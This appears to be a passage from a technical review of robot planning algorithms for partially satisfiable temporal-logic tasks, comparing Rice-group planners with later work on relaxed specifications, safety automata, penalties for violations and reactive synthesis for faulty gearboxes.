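Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, wanted the robot to tell users who can't see its internal limits what had gone wrong. Their method looks for the specification closest to the original that the robot can satisfy, to show the user what is possible. In one of their examples, a robot that accelerates harder follows its planned path less precisely, so the planner has to widen the areas the robot must avoid. This closes off a route that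 looks open on the user's map, and a standard planner reports only that the task is impossible.

Kim and colleagues proved that finding the closest specification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The 2015 Rice paper called this a disadvantage, since its own search over the map and automaton takes polynomial time. The gap is smaller in practice, because Kim and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time heuristic that found the best revision in most of their tests, although they constructed cases where it fails. A revised specification is useful when someone has time to read it before the robot sets off, but a robot that has just braked at a closed door needs a new route.

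### Later measures

Partial success has since become a standard topic. In their 2026 survey, Tumova and colleagues listed three basic planning problems: finding any plan that satisfies the specification, finding the best such plan, and maximizing the degree of satisfaction. Much of the later work gives users more ways to say what they would accept.

In *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021), Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile had the user write rules for replacing or deleting tasks, with a penalty for each. In one of their examples, a car can't reach its destination, T1. The rules allow it to visit T2 instead for a penalty of 5, or one of three other places for penalties of 8, 11 and 14, and it goes to T2. They proved that their framework includes several earlier measures as special cases. One has the same formula as the 2015 distance to satisfaction, and another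 counts the steps left to complete the task, as the conservative method does.

Their rules can also apply to groups of tasks, which would solve the problem of the duster. If the only deletion allowed removes the duster and the desk together, the robot can't drop one and keep the other. But someone has to write the rules, in a notation based on regular expressions. Computation is less of an obstacle, since the combined graph had 986 nodes with 453 rules and a map of 22 locations.

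Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, used the same kind of rules on larger maps. Their example is a trip to a supermarket for bread and ice cream. If the supermarket can't supply them, the user will accept bread from a bakery for a penalty of 5, ice cream from a local shop for 7, or no ice cream for 12. The planner multiplies these penalties by a chosen factor and adds them to the length of the route. With a factor of 1, the shop's ice cream is worth fetching only if the detour adds less than 5 to the route. The search saves time and memory by estimating the remaining work, but it is not guaranteed to find the best route. The method also assumes a complete map.

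Cardona and Vasile's *Partial Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Coordination of Multi-Robot Systems* (2022) uses signal temporal logic, which adds deadlines and numerical quantities to the operators of LTL. The planner satisfies as many parts of the formula as it can and gives priority to those nearest the top level. The user sets priorities with brackets rather than penalties. For example, (a ∧ b) ∧ c favours c, while a ∧ (b ∧ c) favours a. These formulas are logically equivalent, so a user who moves a bracket without thinking about it may change what the robots do.

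Signal temporal logic also allows compromises that the Rice methods don't. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) divides the existing methods into spatial relaxation, temporal relaxation and partial satisfaction. If a robot can't reach a place by its deadline, it could stop short of it, arrive late or skip the visit. The formulas in the Rice papers have no deadlines, and a robot is either in a region or not, so it can compromise only by leaving out a step or breaking a rule.

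Work on self-driving cars has mostly used ranked rules. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), the user sorts the safety rules into priority levels and also gives each rule a weight. The planner in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, and considers violations only if it can't find one. Because such a violation is deliberate, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve the manoeuvre.

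## How safe is a robot that settles for part of its task?

The three methods in the 2016 planner differ in how many chores the robot gives up, but none lets the robot break a prohibition. Lahijanian and colleagues proved this from the product automaton, in which no path can contain a forbidden step. The motion search also discards any motion that would leave the safety automaton without a next state.

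Skipping part of the task doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because it doesn't affect the safety automaton. For example, the janitor robot can skip the plants and go straight to the blackboard without breaking the safety rule, which forbids going straight there only after the robot has actually visited the plants.

The robot can also obey every prohibition by stopping, because only a new entry in its record can break such a rule, and a robot that stands still adds none. Stopping may leave most of the chores undone, but it means the planner never has to choose between two violations.

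### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to a model of the robot and the building. In *Synthesis for Robots*, a review of the field, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) wrote that such guarantees do "not mean that a robot will never fail" and that success in the real world depends on how closely the model matches it. In 2026, Tumova and colleagues still listed modelling fidelity among the challenges.

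The 2016 planner assumes that the map shows every labelled region in the right place, though the map may omit a closed door. If someone has moved the demo area, the robot can drive through it without registering a violation. The planner also assumes that the robot moves exactly as the simulator predicts. The paper describes no safety margin around forbidden regions, so a planned trajectory may pass very close to one, and a small steering error could take the robot inside.

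Another assumption is that the sensor detects obstacles early enough for the robot to stop. This needs checking because the simulated car, at its top speed of 1, cannot stop within its sensor's range of 1.5. The car brakes with a deceleration of 1/6, so its stopping distance from speed v is v² / (2 · 1/6) = 3v², or 3 units at top speed. It can stop within sensor range only at speeds below about 0.7.

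The closed rooms are less of a problem than the lobby, where the car may use third gear and might meet a box that isn't on the map. Lahijanian and colleagues reported no collisions, and random controls may seldom have produced such high speeds, but the paper gives no rule that ties the car's speed to its sensor range. The car in the 2015 simulations had a wider margin. Its top speed was 1/2 and it could brake three times as hard, so it needed only 0.25 units to stop, compared with a sensor range of 1.

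Braking may also take the car off the trajectory that the planner checked, so the car needs enough room to stop without rolling into a forbidden region.

The planner accounts for obstacles that appear but not for ones that disappear. If someone opens a door after the robot has found it closed, the robot still treats it as closed and may skip chores it could do, though this breaks no rule. People and trolleys are more dangerous, because the braking assumption covers obstacles that the robot approaches, not ones that approach the robot.

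The guarantee covers only the rules that the user put in the safety part. The planner can't detect when the user has left out a hazard or listed avoiding it as a chore.

### The power switch

An invented example shows how easily a user could make that mistake. A robot has to switch off the power at p4 and then repair a machine at p3. The user writes this as an ordered task:

¬p3 U (p4 ∧ X F p3)

The planner receives the same formula here as for the janitor's clause about fetching the duster before dusting the desk. Getting the order wrong there wastes a trip, but here it sends the robot to work on a live machine.

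Suppose the door to p4 is closed. The conservative method keeps the robot away from p3, because going there first would put the task automaton in a dead state. The moderate and aggressive methods both skip p4, treat the power as off and send the robot to the machine. The 2016 lemmas still hold, because the robot has followed a fulfilling run with one step deleted and the safety part contains no rule that it could break.

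The user can prevent this by adding "never p3 before p4" to the safety part. The safety automaton then starts in a state with no transition for p3 and moves to one that allows p3 once the robot has been at the switch. Skipping p4 moves the task automaton but leaves the safety automaton in its first state, so no method can send the robot to the machine.

This rule requires the "weak until" operator, which the 2016 grammar lacks. It works like "until" except that the second event need not happen. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, uses weak until so that a run doesn't count as a violation merely because it ends early. One of its rules has the same form as the power-switch rule: after touching raw food, the robot may not pick up ready-to-eat food until it has been sanitized.

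The moderate method would need a further change. After skipping p4, it would find p3 forbidden and plan on the original map to choose the next step to skip. Every safe plan there starts with p4, so the published procedure would choose p4 again, and the task automaton would stay in the same state. The robot wouldn't go to the machine, but the planner could repeat this step forever. Lahijanian and colleagues argued that the method always terminates because skipping eventually leads to an accepting state, but in this case it doesn't.

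Even the corrected rule records only that the robot has visited the switch. If the switch is broken, or someone turns the power back on, the robot will still start the repair.

Software that translates ordinary language into logic could help users write such rules. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes one safeguard that restricts the translation to formulas the planner or verifier can accept, but notes that several kinds of failure remain. The dangerous version of the power-switch task would pass that check because its grammar is correct.

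### Prohibitions with a price

The 2015 planner has no safety part, and every penalty is finite, so the robot may break any prohibition if that lowers the total penalty. The robot did this in the third office task, where Lahijanian and colleagues told it to reach p2 without first crossing p3 or p4.

In the sample run with unknown doors, the robot first planned to reach p2 through the office containing p0, without breaking any rule. It found the door closed and chose to cross p4 instead, which carried a smaller penalty than crossing p3. It expected to visit p0 afterwards and finish with a distance to satisfaction of 1. After crossing p4 and reaching p2, it discovered that the other door to p0 was closed too. It stopped there with a distance of 2, having entered a forbidden region for a plan it couldn't complete.

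This behaviour is reasonable for a carpet. Many prohibitions are really preferences, and a planner that treats them all as absolute will often leave the robot standing still. Penalties also help after a violation. If someone pushes the janitor robot into the demo area, the 2016 safety automaton has no state for this violation, so the planner has no node from which to plan a way out. The 2015 planner can add the penalty and continue.

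A finite penalty is the wrong way to keep a robot away from a live machine, because a long enough list of chores can outweigh it. Raising the penalty doesn't always help. With the power-switch formula, the robot incurs the penalty for missing the switch (p4) whether or not it goes on to p3. If there is also any penalty for missing p3, the plan with the lowest total penalty is to go there, however large the penalty for missing p4. A designer could prevent this with a custom cost function that gives some violations an infinite penalty, but that amounts to restoring the absolute rule.

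Later planners have combined the two approaches. In *Online Motion Planning with Soft Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) used a logic with deadlines and divided the specification into hard rules, which the robot must never break, and soft ones, which it may break for a penalty. They tested their planner in a simplified Pac-Man game with moving obstacles that Pac-Man can detect only when they are close. Hitting an obstacle breaks a hard rule, while crossing grass or reaching a pear late breaks a soft one, so if grass lies in the way, Pac-Man can cross it or take a longer route and miss the deadline.

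In Li and colleagues' planner, the penalty for each violation grows with the time it lasts, so a long walk through the grass has a larger penalty than a short one. The 2015 Rice planner gives both the same penalty. However, Li and colleagues assumed that a separate controller could drive the robot between neighbouring locations, whereas the Rice planners compute the car's motions.

*Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (2020) uses a similar order of priority, with hard tasks first, then soft tasks, then rewards the robot can collect along the way. At each step, the planner looks a fixed number of moves ahead and subtracts a penalty for violating soft tasks from the expected reward. The user sets this penalty, and if it is too small, a large reward may outweigh a soft task.

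### Preparing for every outcome

All of these robots discover problems while moving. The 2018 review calls this approach iterative synthesis and contrasts it with reactive synthesis, which prepares every response in advance. Lahijanian worked on both at Rice.

Lahijanian, Kavraki and Vardi (2014), in *A Sampling-Based Strategy Planner for Nondeterministic Hybrid Systems*, considered a car with a faulty gearbox. When it should shift from second gear to third, it may drop into first instead, with unknown probability. The planner treats the fault as a move by an opponent who wants the car to fail. It looks for a winning strategy, which is a plan that responds to every possible outcome and always gets the car to its goal. The task is to reach a place without hitting anything, not to satisfy a full LTL specification.

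The planner first grows a tree of random motions. Wherever the gearbox might fail, the tree branches to include both outcomes. The planner discards the parts of the tree that never reach the goal, then works backwards from the goal to choose the controls that leave the fewest failing branches. In a second phase, it tries to extend each failing branch to the goal, using nearby successful branches as guides.

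Lahijanian and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments, with 50 runs in each. They also tested a second fault, in which the car might shift to the wrong gear when slowing down from third.

| Environment | One fault: median failing branches before and after improvement | Two faults: median failing branches before and after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cluttered | 6 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Narrow passage | 7 → 0 | 11 → 0 |
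| Very narrow passage | 8 → 0 | 11 → 0 |
| Maze | 14 → 1 | 20 → 5 |

The planner spent 60 seconds on the first phase and up to 240 on the second. Spending all 300 seconds on the first phase made little difference to the number of failing branches. If no branches fail, the car reaches the goal whatever the gearbox does. Other results are harder to interpret because they don't measure how likely each branch is. A strategy with one failing branch could fail on most trips if the fault that leads to it is common.

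The second phase depends heavily on the strategy from the first, and the planner can't go back if that strategy leads to a dead end. Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2023), in *Sampling-based Reactive Synthesis for Nondeterministic Hybrid Systems*, removed this limitation by alternating between choosing a promising strategy and extending it. At each point in the tree, their planner picks the control with the lowest value of

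Q − b √(2 ln N / n).

Q is the lowest share of failing branches the planner has found for that control. N is the number of times it has visited the point, n is the number of times it has tried the control, and b is a constant. The second term makes the planner favour controls it has seldom tried. Ho and colleagues used this term to prove that the planner is probabilistically complete, since the planner eventually tries every strategy in the tree again.

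In their tests, however, they set b to 0.0005. At that setting, a control tried once could overtake a much-used one whose Q was 0.1 lower only if N had more than 8,000 digits. The term probably did little more than break ties, and the good results came from extending the strategies that already looked best.

Those results were much better than the older planner's. Ho and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of the four environments, with a limit of 300 seconds, and counted how often each planner found a winning strategy for the car with one gearbox fault.

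| Environment | 2014 planner: success | 2014 planner: average time (s) | 2023 planner: success | 2023 planner: average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 78.1 | 100% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 82% | 113.1 | 100% | 8.3 |
| 3 | 44% | 153.7 | 99% | 23.0 |
| 4 | 10% | 222.5 | 93% | 57.9 |

With two faults, the 2023 planner succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials and the older one in 4% to 96%. The older planner's scores are lower than its own paper suggests. In that paper, the median number of failing branches was zero in three environments, which implies success in at least about half the runs there, so the settings or hardware probably differed.

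If time runs out, the 2023 planner returns the strategy with the smallest share of failing branches. This is also partial success, but unlike the janitor, which does some of its chores whatever it finds, a robot with a partial strategy completes the whole task in some outcomes and may achieve nothing in others.

The 2023 planner can also handle deadlines and tasks written in temporal logic. In one example, a robot has to reach a charger within two minutes, but if it gets wet, it must first spend ten seconds drying on a carpet. Its steering is imprecise, so it may enter a puddle it is trying to avoid. When there is enough space, the planner chooses a route that stays dry despite the steering error. In a more cluttered room, it prepares two routes, one directly to the charger and one by way of the carpet. The 2016 guarantee, by contrast, assumes that steering is precise.

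In another example, a rover searches a burning building, where any room may be blocked or may contain a trapped person. If it finds someone, it has to stay and protect them until the rescue team arrives. If every room is blocked or empty, it has to reach the exit within 20 seconds and report its map. The specification includes this fallback, so a blocked room doesn't make the task impossible, and the robot never has to guess what the user would accept instead. Ho and colleagues computed strategies for three rooms within 20 seconds and demonstrated a two-room version on a real wheeled robot.

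The user of the power-switch robot could write a similar fallback that tells the robot to go back and report if the door to p4 is closed. But the user has to think of the closed door beforehand, and a winning strategy covers only the outcomes in the model. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to help repair the robot's controller when reality departs from those assumptions. The Boulder group continued its work on planning ahead with the 2026 planner that it tested on a fork in the road.

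### Telling the user

Explanation gets more emphasis in Lahijanian's published views than in the Rice planners. The 2018 review by Kress-Gazit and colleagues names feedback, alongside guarantees, as one of the main advantages of formal synthesis. If no controller can satisfy a specification, a counterexample shows how the robot would fail. Software can use the counterexample to explain the problem and suggest a task the robot could achieve. Software can also point out contradictions and redundant rules, which is useful because specifications are often written by people, who make mistakes.

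The 2016 planner gives much less feedback. Its main procedure returns "true" whether the robot has finished every chore or only as much as the chosen method allows. Someone who saw only that result wouldn't know that the robot had skipped the power switch. The planner could list the skipped steps, since it chooses them itself.

In *Social Trust* (2016), Lahijanian and Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford argued that better engineering alone can't ensure a safe and productive partnership between people and robots. They cited a fatal crash involving a Tesla and called for researchers from several disciplines to develop a formal theory of trust for reasoning about decisions to cooperate or compete with a robot.
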